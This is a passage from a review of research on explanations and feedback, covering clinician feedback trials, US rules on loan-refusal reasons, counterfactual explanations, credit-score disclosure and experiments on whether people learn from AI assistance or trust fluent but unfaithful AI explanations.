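A large randomised trial has compared the two emails, but its results don't appear to be public as of December 2026. The registry entry, which Syfrah (2023) reproduces, gives a start date of May 2024 and a target of 3,500 participants. One group received the standard email and the other received it with the extra message. The trial was complete and in analysis by July 2025. In October, MPOG (2025) reported that the analysis was still under way and that 48 sites had taken part in the trial or its pilot.

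The main outcome is a success rate:

M = cases in which the clinician met a measure ÷ all cases that the measure covered

The researchers add up the cases for every measure that had room to improve, meaning average performance was below 90% in the six months before the trial. They leave out patient outcomes, such as whether patients felt sick after surgery, because clinicians have less control over them.

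This outcome is a demanding test of a message about one measure. If the highlighted measure accounts for a fifth of a clinician's cases and improves by 5 points, M rises by only 1 point. M may also miss some successes. If January and February were typical for the invented anaesthetist and her peers, M would exclude her muscle tests because the average was above 90% before the trial, so it would not reflect a message that stopped her from slipping further.

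Both groups received feedback, so the trial will show whether putting one message first is better than sending the chart alone, but not whether the chart itself works. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Precision Feedback to Improve Health Care Quality*, the researchers planned to exclude, after the trial, anyone who hadn't qualified for a precision message in most months. The two groups will still be comparable if the researchers also run the software on the control group's figures and exclude people by the same rule, but not otherwise.

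The secondary outcomes are how often staff click through from the email and log in to MPOG's dashboard, where they can review individual cases. Clinicians often leave such dashboards unopened, just as many of the Utah teachers never looked at their feedback. *Improving Engagement With a Process Measure Dashboard Through Precision Feedback*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a second trial that first gives clinicians only a dashboard, then adds precision feedback after 9 months for one group and 12 for another. As its title indicates, this trial is about engagement rather than the quality of care.

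## Telling loan applicants why they were refused

American lenders have to tell applicants why they were refused credit. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must comply. A refused applicant typically receives an *adverse action notice*, a letter that gives the main reasons as short standard phrases, or *reason codes*. The Senate committee that supported the requirement in 1976 expected it to expose discrimination and to teach applicants where their credit was weak.

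According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), the reasons lenders give for refusing credit must be "specific", must include the principal ones, and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders therefore have a legal duty to report accurately what the model used, but not to make the reasons seem sensible. The official commentary on Regulation B, quoted by the credit-data trade association CDIA, requires lenders to give the actual reason even when its link to creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant".

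### From a score to two phrases

Suppose a lender's scorecard awards points for four factors, and the lender approves anyone with at least 200. An invented applicant gets 170. To find the reasons, a program compares her points for each factor with the average in a reference group:

shortfall = reference group's average points − applicant's points

The lender first has to choose the reference group. The table uses two: all applicants, and those who only just passed, with exactly 200 points. The program then ranks the factors by shortfall, keeps the largest few and looks up the standard phrase for each.

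| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 75 | 15 | 62 | 2 |
| Share of existing loans still unpaid | 35 | 55 | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Age of accounts | 30 | 40 | 10 | 48 | 18 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 170 | 215 | 45 | 200 | 30 |

If the notice gives two reasons, the first comparison produces "Proportion of loan balances to loan amounts is too high" and "Number of accounts with delinquency". The second produces "Length of time accounts have been established" and then the phrase about loan balances. The second notice leaves out her late payments because the people who only just passed had nearly as many, and made up for them with older accounts.

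Both notices are accurate, and the commentary accepts both methods. Comparing her with all applicants explains why her score was lower than usual. Comparing her with people who barely passed explains why the lender refused her, which is closer to what she wants to know. But the first factor in that notice is one she can change only by waiting.

When a scorecard only adds up points, an applicant's shortfall from the average on a factor is that factor's SHAP value with the sign reversed. If the model lets factors interact, the lender needs an attribution method to divide the gap in scores among them, and still has to choose a reference group.

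Turning the ranking into phrases discards most of the detail. The phrase about loan balances doesn't tell the applicant how much she would need to repay, and the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against someone. Still, a phrase can be too vague to be lawful. For example, according to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*, federal guidance requires a lender that reduces a customer's credit limit because of their spending to give details of the behaviour that counted against them, rather than just cite "purchasing history".

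### Withdrawn guidance and an unchanged duty

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has since withdrawn that guidance, and its position on AI has changed more than once. In 2020 it emphasised that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" (RegReport, *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA*, 2020). Two years later it issued Circular 2022-03, mainly to say that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders can rely on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms only if the reasons they tick are specific and are the principal reasons for the decision.

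The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the circulars only interpreted ECOA and Regulation B, which remain in force. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03" that restates this duty. The CFPB's public log of recent updates doesn't include it, but the log may not cover circulars. The number may also be a mistake for 2022-03.

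Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. The new rule removes "disparate impact", under which a lending practice could be illegal because it harmed one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special-purpose credit programmes.

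From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This could help someone whose file contains a stranger's late payment, which a reason code alone might not reveal. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that at present, when a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing their rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained that history.

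### A reason is not advice

The hypothetical applicant may read "Proportion of loan balances to loan amounts is too high" as advice to repay some of her loans. If she repays enough to match the average applicant, she will gain 20 points, reach a score of 190 and be refused again. The reason she received was correct, but it did not include what would be enough for approval.

For that she needs a counterfactual. Suppose the scorecard gives 65 points to people who have repaid at least three-quarters of their loans. The lender could then write, "Had you repaid three-quarters of your loans, we would have approved you," because the extra 30 points would take her to exactly 200. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, describe an earlier method by Ustun and colleagues that searches for changes within a person's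 reach:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's current record, a is a change to it, f is the model, and A(x) is the set of changes open to her. The cost measures how hard each change would be. A lender seldom knows whether an applicant has savings or could earn more, so it has to guess both A(x) and the cost.

A counterfactual, even a feasible one, describes a situation in which the applicant would have been approved, but not how to reach it. Singh and colleagues propose adding actions the applicant could take, such as "pay off your car loan", in what they call a *directive explanation*. In their design, a planning program searches for actions that lead from the applicant's present situation to the counterfactual one, taking into account what each action would require of the applicant and how likely it is to work.

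### Being told to get a better job

Singh and colleagues recruited online workers to find out whether people want such directions, and analysed the answers of 54. Each participant played a loan officer and ranked three explanations for each of 15 decisions, nine refusals and six approvals. One explanation gave only the counterfactual. Another added a specific action, and the third added a general kind of action, such as reducing total debt. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, using tips from financial advice websites, and made them about equally long.

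Participants ranked the specific action first in 49% of the rankings, the general direction in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 25%. Random choices would have put each first about 33% of the time, so people clearly favoured specific actions, but they ranked general directions first less often than chance. They ranked the specific action last 22% of the time.

Participants' reactions depended largely on whether the suggested action seemed feasible. In one scenario, Evan earned $30,000 a year, and the model would have approved his loan if he had earned more than $42,000. The directive explanations suggested changing jobs, finding a second job or getting a promotion. Many participants found this condescending or impolite, and one pointed out that Evan might not be able to increase his income. Financial advice websites often give the same tips, but people may resent them in a lender's refusal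 letter. The plain counterfactual also did relatively well in three scenarios where the lender had approved the loan, partly because it showed how close the customer had come to being refused.

The study measured what people would send to someone else. None of the participants had just been refused a loan, and people's preferences can change when the bad news is about them, as happened with SkillSum's reports. The participants also didn't have to follow the advice, so a preference for "pay off your car loan" doesn't show that anyone would do it after reading that sentence.

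### Changes that nobody can make

Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to stop programs from recommending the impossible. They sorted inputs into four groups and wrote sentence templates for each:

| Kind of input | Invented example | How the text treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Directly changeable | Amount of the loan | Recommends a new value |
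| Indirectly changeable | Spare income each month | Recommends taking steps towards a new value |
| Unchangeable, not sensitive | A default three years ago | States that another value would have given a better chance |
| Unchangeable and sensitive | Age | States that it contributed to the result |

People can directly change few of the inputs that models use. Salimi and colleagues classed only 9 of 131 inputs as directly changeable in six public datasets on health, education and finance. For a dataset of loan applications, the figure was 4 of 67.

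Their program rewords a finished counterfactual instead of searching for a new one, so its advice can fail. Suppose the applicant is 30 and asked for $10,000, and the search finds that a 45-year-old asking for $8,000 would have been approved. The text will recommend the smaller loan and mention age as a fact. But the model approved the two changes together, and a 30-year-old who asks for $8,000 might still be refused. To avoid this, the search has to hold fixed the inputs that the applicant can't change.

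Applicants may also be unable to change an input because it doesn't exist yet. In a preliminary study, Salimi and colleagues showed 33 students counterfactuals for rejected loan applications and asked them to write advice. Many of the students told applicants to increase the "total principal received" or reduce "recoveries" to zero. These inputs record how much of a loan the borrower has repaid and how much the lender has recovered after a default, so neither exists for someone who has just been refused a loan. Advice can therefore match the counterfactual and still make no sense, because the model used information that isn't available when someone applies.

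In the main study, people with relevant knowledge rated texts about heart disease, school results or credit. One group read the new texts, and the other read baseline texts that treated every input as changeable and even recommended changing one's parents' level of education. The new texts scored significantly higher for feasibility in all three subjects, and for acceptability in health and education but not finance. They did not score significantly higher for clarity of expression or sensitivity, although the abstract implies that they did in most subjects. The gains are modest given how unrealistic the baseline was. Each group had only about ten people per subject, and the researchers did not assign people to groups at random.

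The classification can't account for a person's circumstances, either. One reader of the new finance texts objected to a recommendation to switch from owning a home to renting, because the applicant would have to sell the house. Readers also wanted more guidance on how to make the changes, which Singh and colleagues' directive explanations would supply.

### Why feasible advice can fail

Suppose the invented applicant spends a year repaying three-quarters of her loans and applies again. By then the lender may have retrained its model on newer data, so that her repayments earn 60 points instead of 65, or raised the pass mark to 210. A lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, but it would then have to approve some people whom its current model rates as too risky.

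Other inputs may change too. Singh and colleagues found the $42,000 threshold for Evan by changing only his income, but the model also used his five years with his employer. If he follows the advice by changing jobs, his income may rise while his length of employment falls to zero, and nobody checked what the model would do then. Some inputs improve without any effort, such as the age of the invented applicant's accounts. A year later they will be a year older, which may earn her a few points whether or not she has followed the advice. A lender that counted how many advised applicants succeeded the second time would therefore overestimate the effect of the advice.

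As with any attribution, the factor may also not affect whether the applicant repays. If she borrows from her brother to pay off her car loan, her score will rise although she owes as much as before. Raising a predicted mark in this way would be pointless for a student, but a higher score can get the applicant a loan because the lender acts on it. She may then be unable to afford the loan, and if many applicants do the same, outstanding loans will stop predicting defaults and the lender will have to retrain its model.

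### Showing 400,000 borrowers their credit scores

Much better evidence on behaviour comes from *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019), a trial run with the American student-loan company Sallie Mae on 406,994 of its borrowers. From June 2015, all of them could log in to see their FICO score, a widely used measure of creditworthiness. The researchers randomly chose about 90% to receive quarterly emails saying that the score was available, and the rest received none.

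After a year, 17.5% of the borrowers who were not sent the emails had been at least 30 days late with a payment in the previous six months. The emails reduced this share by 0.7 percentage points, or about 4%, and raised the average FICO score by 0.67 points. These effects are small, but the emails cost very little, and fewer than half of the people who received them had opened one.

The emails increased the share of borrowers who had looked at their score by 8.1 percentage points, from about 12%. Dividing the effect of the emails by this increase, as in the trial of reminders for programming instructors, gives a 9-percentage-point reduction in late payments among those who looked because of an email. That would cut their late payments roughly in half, which is a large effect for a web page. But these emails may also have reduced late payments directly, by reminding people to pay their bills.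 Adding information about the consequences of a low score, or about what other borrowers were doing, made no difference, which suggests that the wording mattered little but doesn't rule out a reminder effect. The 0.7-point reduction is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on how the emails worked.

Some borrowers stopped receiving emails after three quarters. A year later, their rate of late payments was 0.35 points below the control group's, compared with 0.51 points for those who still received emails. The difference between these two reductions was not significant, and Homonoff and colleagues suggest that a single change, such as setting up automatic payments, may have had a lasting effect. But the 0.35-point reduction was not significantly different from zero either, so the trial doesn't clearly show that the improvement outlasted the emails.

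Most of the benefit went to people with fairly low scores, between 600 and 638, whose late payments fell by 3.2 points. The tenth of borrowers with the lowest scores had no similar fall. More of their debts were at least 90 days overdue, and a borrower that far behind may need money more than information. Similarly, the drivers in the insurance trial who used their phones most did not improve.

### What the reasons added

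Borrowers who logged in saw the score and, beside it, two reason codes from the same stock of phrases as those in the invented notice. The emails contained neither the score nor the reasons. Because everyone who saw the score on the page also saw reasons, the trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the reasons.

Homonoff and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by comparing borrowers whose codes pointed to something they could do, such as paying on time, with borrowers whose codes did not. The emails reduced late payments by an estimated 0.87 points in the first group and 0.41 in the second. A larger reduction in the first group is what one would expect if actionable reasons help, but the difference of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 1.2, so it may be due to chance. The codes were also based on credit records, not randomly assigned. Borrowers with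 a code about late payments had more late payments to eliminate, so they might have improved more than the other group even without seeing any codes.

A survey suggests that seeing the score itself accounted for at least part of the emails' effect. In the control group, which got no emails, 51.5% of borrowers knew roughly what their score was. The emails raised this by 7.1 percentage points, mainly because more people thought they knew their score and fewer overestimated it. The emails did not improve people's knowledge of which habits help or harm a credit score, but over 90% of the control group already gave the right answer about all but one of the habits. Fewer than 1% of borrowers answered the survey, and they had higher scores than the rest, so these results may not hold for everyone. But if most borrowers already know that they should pay on time, they can't learn much from a standard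 phrase saying so, while they may still be surprised by a disappointing score.

These borrowers already had loans, and the page didn't explain a refusal. Refused applicants may be more motivated to act on a reason, or too discouraged to try. A lender could test this by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive the usual reason codes, the codes with a counterfactual, or the codes with a counterfactual and a specific action. It would then need to record who applied again and whom it approved, and follow the approved borrowers long enough to see whether they repaid. Without repayment data, the lender couldn't tell applicants who had become better able to repay from those who had only learned how to raise their scores.

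## Experiments that test people after the explanation is taken away

The student-loan trial couldn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the score. In a laboratory, researchers can vary the explanation alone, then remove the help and give everyone the same test. But few studies of AI advice give people much chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of people making decisions with AI, only six of which told participants how their decisions had turned out.

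### Which meal has more fat?

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three online experiments that measured learning about nutrition. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre). Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants answered one question on each fact before getting any help, one with help, and one after the help was removed. The quiz covered eight facts in random order and took about six minutes.

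Suppose the question is whether avocado toast or toast with jam has more fat. The researchers varied what participants saw:

| Condition | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|
| Bare feedback | Nothing | "Correct" or "Not quite" |
| Feedback with explanation | Nothing | The same, plus "Avocados are a significant source of fat" |
| AI recommendation and explanation | The AI's choice and the sentence about avocados | No feedback |
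| Own answer first, then AI | Nothing | The AI's choice and the sentence, with a chance to switch |
| AI explanation only | The sentence about avocados | No feedback |

The AI, called the Meal Assistant, was simulated. Its advice was always correct, although the instructions warned participants that it might not be.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the room a person had to improve, or to get worse:

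change = (after − before) ÷ (1 − before), if the score rose
change = (after − before) ÷ before, if it fell

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has closed half the gap to a perfect score and gets 0.5. A figure above zero doesn't prove that people learned, because each person answered, on average, fewer than three questions per condition at each stage. With so few questions, someone whose true accuracy stayed at 70% would still average about 0.1 by chance. The figures are therefore informative only when compared with those for bare feedback, which the same people also received.

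| Kind of AI help | Immediate benefit: AI help | Immediate benefit: bare feedback | Learning: AI help | Learning: bare feedback | Learning: feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then AI (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

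People made better decisions while they had any of the three kinds of AI help, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than feedback alone. The effect on learning was between small and medium (r = 0.23), and a replication with at least 270 new participants gave the same result.

No experiment directly compared an explanation alone with an explanation plus a recommendation. Most participants who saw recommendations were unpaid volunteers, while most in the original explanation-only experiment were paid. Payment probably doesn't account for the result, since the replication used only volunteers.

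### Why leaving out the answer might help

Gajos and Mamykina hypothesize that people learn from an explanation when they have to think it through. Someone who sees the recommendation can choose the avocado toast and skip the reason, while someone who sees only the sentence about avocados has to find the avocado and work out which meal the sentence supports. Research on teaching makes this plausible. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain material to themselves produced moderate gains.

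A questionnaire gave some further support. With the explanation alone, people who enjoy hard thinking learned more than those who don't (0.39 against 0.26), while neither kind of feedback showed such a difference. But nobody measured effort itself, and a later result fits less well. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used data from 142 people to train an algorithm to choose which kind of help each person should get. When the goal was learning, the algorithm chose explanations alone, or help on request, more often for people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

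The experiment in which people answered first is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. These participants had to think before they saw the AI's choice, yet they learned no more than with bare feedback. Ordinary feedback with an explanation used almost the same procedure, in which people answered and then read the same sentence about avocados, but they learned about three times as much from it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to a human expert, or to feedback on a test, than to optional advice from an AI. Certainty may matter too, because people who read "Not quite" know they have made a mistake, whereas they can dismiss a different opinion from an experimental computer system. Leaving out the answer may therefore be only one way to get people to use an explanation, since plainly correcting them worked about as well.

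Here, people learned a fact about food that would be true whatever any model did. Someone who thought hard about a SHAP value would mainly learn how the model behaves. The two kinds of knowledge can coincide, as in an experiment on blood alcohol by Warren and colleagues. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes this experiment, in which the "AI" was the Widmark equation, a standard formula for estimating blood alcohol. People who had trained with counterfactual explanations got 63.6% of new cases right, compared with 61.4% after causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group.

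### Explaining the difference from what people would choose

An AI that never gives its answer has limited uses. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation that teaches people even when the AI also gives its answer. Their explanation, like some of the letters to students, is based on the contrastive theory and compares the AI's choice with the one the person probably had in mind.

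Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates.

To guess what a participant has in mind, the system uses a second model, fitted to choices that laypeople made without help. For Natalie, this model predicts resistance training. The system then compares the two exercises using weights fitted to an exercise scientist's choices:

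difference = expert weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

With invented numbers, the calculation for Natalie might look like this:

| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muscle building | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoor and group activity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | +2 |

This is the same subtraction that gave the loan applicant's shortfall, but here the reference is the likely human answer. GPT-4 turns the rows that differ into text and adds any background a reader needs, such as what pilates does for the muscles.

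The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of explanation or to no AI. In paraphrase, the explanations for Natalie were:

- **One-sided:** Pilates is gentle enough for her fitness, builds strength and flexibility, and usually takes place indoors in a group.
- **Contrastive, with a predicted alternative:** Many people would choose resistance training. It may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, which she also wants.
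- **Contrastive, after the participant's own answer:** You chose resistance training. It may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.
- **Contrastive, with a random alternative:** The text compares pilates with an exercise drawn at random, perhaps boxing, and still presents it as what many people would choose.

The analysis covered 628 American adults recruited through Prolific. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned help, then five more alone. The table shows the share of the last five that they answered correctly, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

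| Help during the middle questions | Final score | Effect compared with no AI (d) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.30, not significant |
| Contrastive, random alternative | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Contrastive, after own answer | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Contrastive, predicted alternative | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The explanations with a predicted alternative also led to significantly more learning than the one-sided ones (d = 0.35). While they had help, both groups chose the right exercise in 56–58% of cases, compared with about 31% without AI, so including the alternative improved learning without reducing immediate accuracy. However, people who saw the alternative were no less likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

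The best group scored about three-quarters of a question higher than the group without AI, and 0.4 of a question higher than the one-sided group. One-sided explanations may still teach something, even though their effect was not significant. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from 0.03 to 0.57, and the effect lost significance only when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

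It is less clear that the benefit came from predicting people's misconceptions. A predicted alternative did only marginally better than a random one (p = .09), perhaps because even a random exercise met some of the person's needs. Explanations based on a participant's own answer, which is a perfect prediction of what they had in mind, were not significantly better than one-sided ones, and this is harder to reconcile with the theory. People may have been less receptive after committing to an answer. These participants reported feeling less competent and less free than people who saw a predicted alternative.

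For the contrastive texts, GPT-4 received the points on which each exercise was better, according to the expert weights. For the one-sided texts, it received only the AI's choice, the description of the person and a list of general criteria, so these texts may have been worse informed as well as less contrastive.

The researchers also excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI. Similar people could remain in the group without AI and lower its average, so the estimated effect of 0.65 is probably somewhat too high, even with the adjustment for earlier scores. The comparisons among the four kinds of explanation don't have this problem.

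Among participants who had AI help, learning did not correlate with how competent they felt and had a very slight negative correlation with how much they enjoyed the task (r = −0.09).

### A racing coach that showed the line

People in both of these studies read a short text at their own pace, whereas a driver has to turn an explanation into movement. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance*, tested an AI coach on 41 licensed drivers who had never learned to race. Each drove a practice lap and a fast lap of a Californian circuit in a simulator with a full car cabin. They then rode along for four laps while the AI drove, and drove two more laps themselves.

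The lesson was mainly about the racing line, the path that lets a car keep its speed through corners. It often follows the edge of the track, whereas ordinary drivers keep to the middle of a lane. The main measure was the average distance between a driver's position and the ideal racing line.

| What the coach provided | Drivers | Change in distance from the ideal line |
|---|---|---|
| Driving only, no explanation | 10 | Moved further away |
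| Spoken positions: "Move the car to the left edge of the track" | 10 | Closer, by 0.3 metres relative to the first group |
| Spoken positions and spoken reasons: "Moving to the left will widen the arc of the next turn" | 11 | Closer, but not significantly so relative to the first group |
| A green line on the track and the same spoken reasons | 10 | Closer, by 0.3 metres relative to the first group |

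Drivers who heard positions without reasons increased their top speed by 9 miles per hour less than drivers who got no explanation, and their lap times appeared to improve less too (p = .08). Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the drivers who heard only positions concentrated on position because the coach never mentioned speed. Holding a line is also easier at lower speeds. The medical students who learned from the surgical tutor similarly became more careful but slower.

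Drivers who saw the line and heard the reasons moved closer to it without a significant loss of speed. Those who heard everything told interviewers it was too much to take in. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that positions are better shown than spoken, which makes sense, because "the left edge" doesn't tell a driver exactly where to aim. But they report no direct comparison of the spoken and visual versions, and the groups' ratings of mental load did not differ significantly. They also removed extreme line measurements when a car had gone far off the track, and with about ten drivers per group, a few exclusions can change the result.

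Across all groups, lap times fell by an average of 13.8 seconds. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because everyone was driving an unfamiliar simulator and had two laps' more experience the second time. Even the drivers without explanations had watched the AI drive, so no group shows what practice alone would have achieved. Kaufman and colleagues think the gains were too large to be explained by practice, but they didn't test this. The distance from the line is better evidence, because drivers without instructions didn't get closer to it with practice.

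The researchers based the coach's explanations on advice from four human instructors, not on how the AI driving the car chose its actions. That AI was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. "Moving to the left will widen the arc" is a good reason to move left, whether or not the AI computes anything like it.

Drivers' opinions again revealed little. Ninety percent agreed that the coach was helpful. Confidence rose after the session, with no significant difference between groups, even though the drivers without explanations had moved further from the line.

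### Newer experiments disagree about giving the answer

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments exactly, but several have tested the same ideas. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, found no learning. They asked 1,200 people to tell apart three similar species of wild bee in photographs, first ten without help, then ten with AI, then ten more without help. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, with or without its confidence. Others also saw visual features marked as relevant or not, or similar photographs from the training data. In every group, accuracy rose with the AI and then fell back to about where it had started.

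Gajos and Mamykina's hypothesis would predict this, since every participant received the answer. But no comparison group worked entirely without AI, so tiredness could have hidden some learning. Participants also earned only six cents for each set of tasks, which gave them little reason to study details such as a bee's abdomen.

Complete answers can even leave people worse off. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot. They later did worse in an exam than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave some people GPT-5 for 11 fraction problems, then removed it for three more. As its title indicates, people did worse on their own after having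 access to the AI.

Yet medical trainees learned from an AI that gave them its answer. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 novices judged whether lumps on lung scans were cancerous. In the second experiment, one group judged the first 15 scans with the AI's help, including its estimated probability of cancer. On the next 15, without help, this group got 87.7% right, compared with 77.8% for those who had worked alone throughout, a difference of about one and a half scans.

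The AI also helped when it appeared only in a 25-minute training workshop. In the first experiment, trainees saw an outline of each lump, its probability of cancer and seven measurements, such as volume. They later got 71.0% of scans right without help, compared with 67.8% for trainees whose workshop hadn't used the AI. The second experiment left out the explanatory measurements. He and colleagues describe its effect as smaller, but the gain was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 in the first experiment. The experiments show that novices can learn from examples with very little explanation. They can't show whether the measurements helped, because they scored different sets of scans.

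He and colleagues suggest that learning depends on whether people still engage with the case. A student can copy a chatbot's solution without reading the problem, but the trainees always had the scan in front of them and had to make the diagnosis themselves. They also had reasons to try, since they were learning their profession and the best performers won a prize. This fits the idea that learning takes effort, but it means people can make that effort even when they are shown the answer.

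Withholding the AI's answer doesn't guarantee learning either. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people who were checking news claims to three groups. The first explored evidence with an AI that gave no verdict, the second read the AI's verdict with its sources, and the third read unrelated news. Immediately afterwards, both AI groups judged about 84% of claims correctly, compared with 59% in the third group. Ten days later, on new claims and without the AI, the three groups scored 58.7%, 60.8% and 61.4%, respectively.

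This test was harder than the nutrition quiz because evidence about one news story rarely settles another, whereas someone who has learned that avocados are fatty can use that fact in the next question about avocados. To do better on new claims, people had to learn how to check a claim, which is much closer to transfer. The version without a verdict may still have indirectly given people one, since one of its tools retrieved and summarised professional fact-checks.

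### Ten minutes is not ten days

In the nutrition and exercise studies, as in the 2025 surgical trial, people took the final test in the same session in which they got help. A design that teaches people nothing within minutes probably won't teach them anything later by itself, but early gains may not last. In both AI groups of the *Althea* experiment, even accuracy on claims that people had already judged fell from about 85% to 58% over the ten days.

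Repeated practice with an AI doesn't necessarily improve people's judgment without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people who discussed news items with an AI in three sessions over four weeks. Their unaided accuracy, measured before the AI helped in each session, was 6.8 percentage points lower at the end than at the start (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). The study found no sign of a lasting skill, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the AI affected the result.

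The choice of participants also limits the conclusions. Paid online workers have a reason to finish quickly, and volunteers who take a nutrition quiz are probably curious about nutrition. A doctor responsible for a real patient might study an explanation more carefully than either group, or might have less time for it. Researchers also can't learn much about AI's effects by comparing people who choose to use it with people who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but the people who asked may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

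Longer studies also lose participants. Churina and colleagues later added a group that checked claims by searching the web without AI. Ten days later, when participants judged five new claims without help, this group got 77.1% right, far more than any other group. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between this group and the others, and only 46% of it returned for the second test, compared with 67–75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been the ones who were good at judging claims without help.

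## When a fluent explanation makes people trust a wrong answer

A language model can write a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Sun's (2026) thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. An explanation can be highly plausible and completely unfaithful to the model. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) calls such texts *bogus explanations* and tests what people do with them.

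### A plausible reason for either answer

Eighty people each guessed whether ten songs from the Eurovision Song Contests of 1980 to 1998 had finished first or last, after reading the lyrics and hearing a 20-second clip of each song. They then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Half of them also read a reason for each prediction.

The AI was fictitious, and a program chose its predictions so that half were wrong and some contradicted the participant's own guess. To produce the explanations, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain. One explanation linked a predicted win to the determination in the chosen line, then praised the singer's "emotive delivery" and the upbeat tempo, even though participants had read that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

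| | Prediction only | Prediction and bogus text |
|---|---|---|
| Songs guessed correctly before seeing the AI | 63% | 70% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed and was right | 11% | 11% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed and was wrong | 9% | 7% |
| People who switched at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Median self-reported trust, from −2 to 2 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

The bogus texts had no measurable effect on what people did, but the experiment had little chance of detecting one. The AI contradicted each person only four or five times, and people switched in about 8% of those cases, or roughly 15 times per group. Participants had also committed to an answer first, which may have made them less receptive, as may also have happened in the exercise experiment. The trust scores come from only 31 people, so the slightly higher trust in the group with bogus texts may be due to chance.

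Only two of the 23 people who commented on the texts called them implausible, and none pointed out that some texts mentioned things the AI couldn't have known. When asked what the AI had based its predictions on, participants even mentioned the melody and the instruments.

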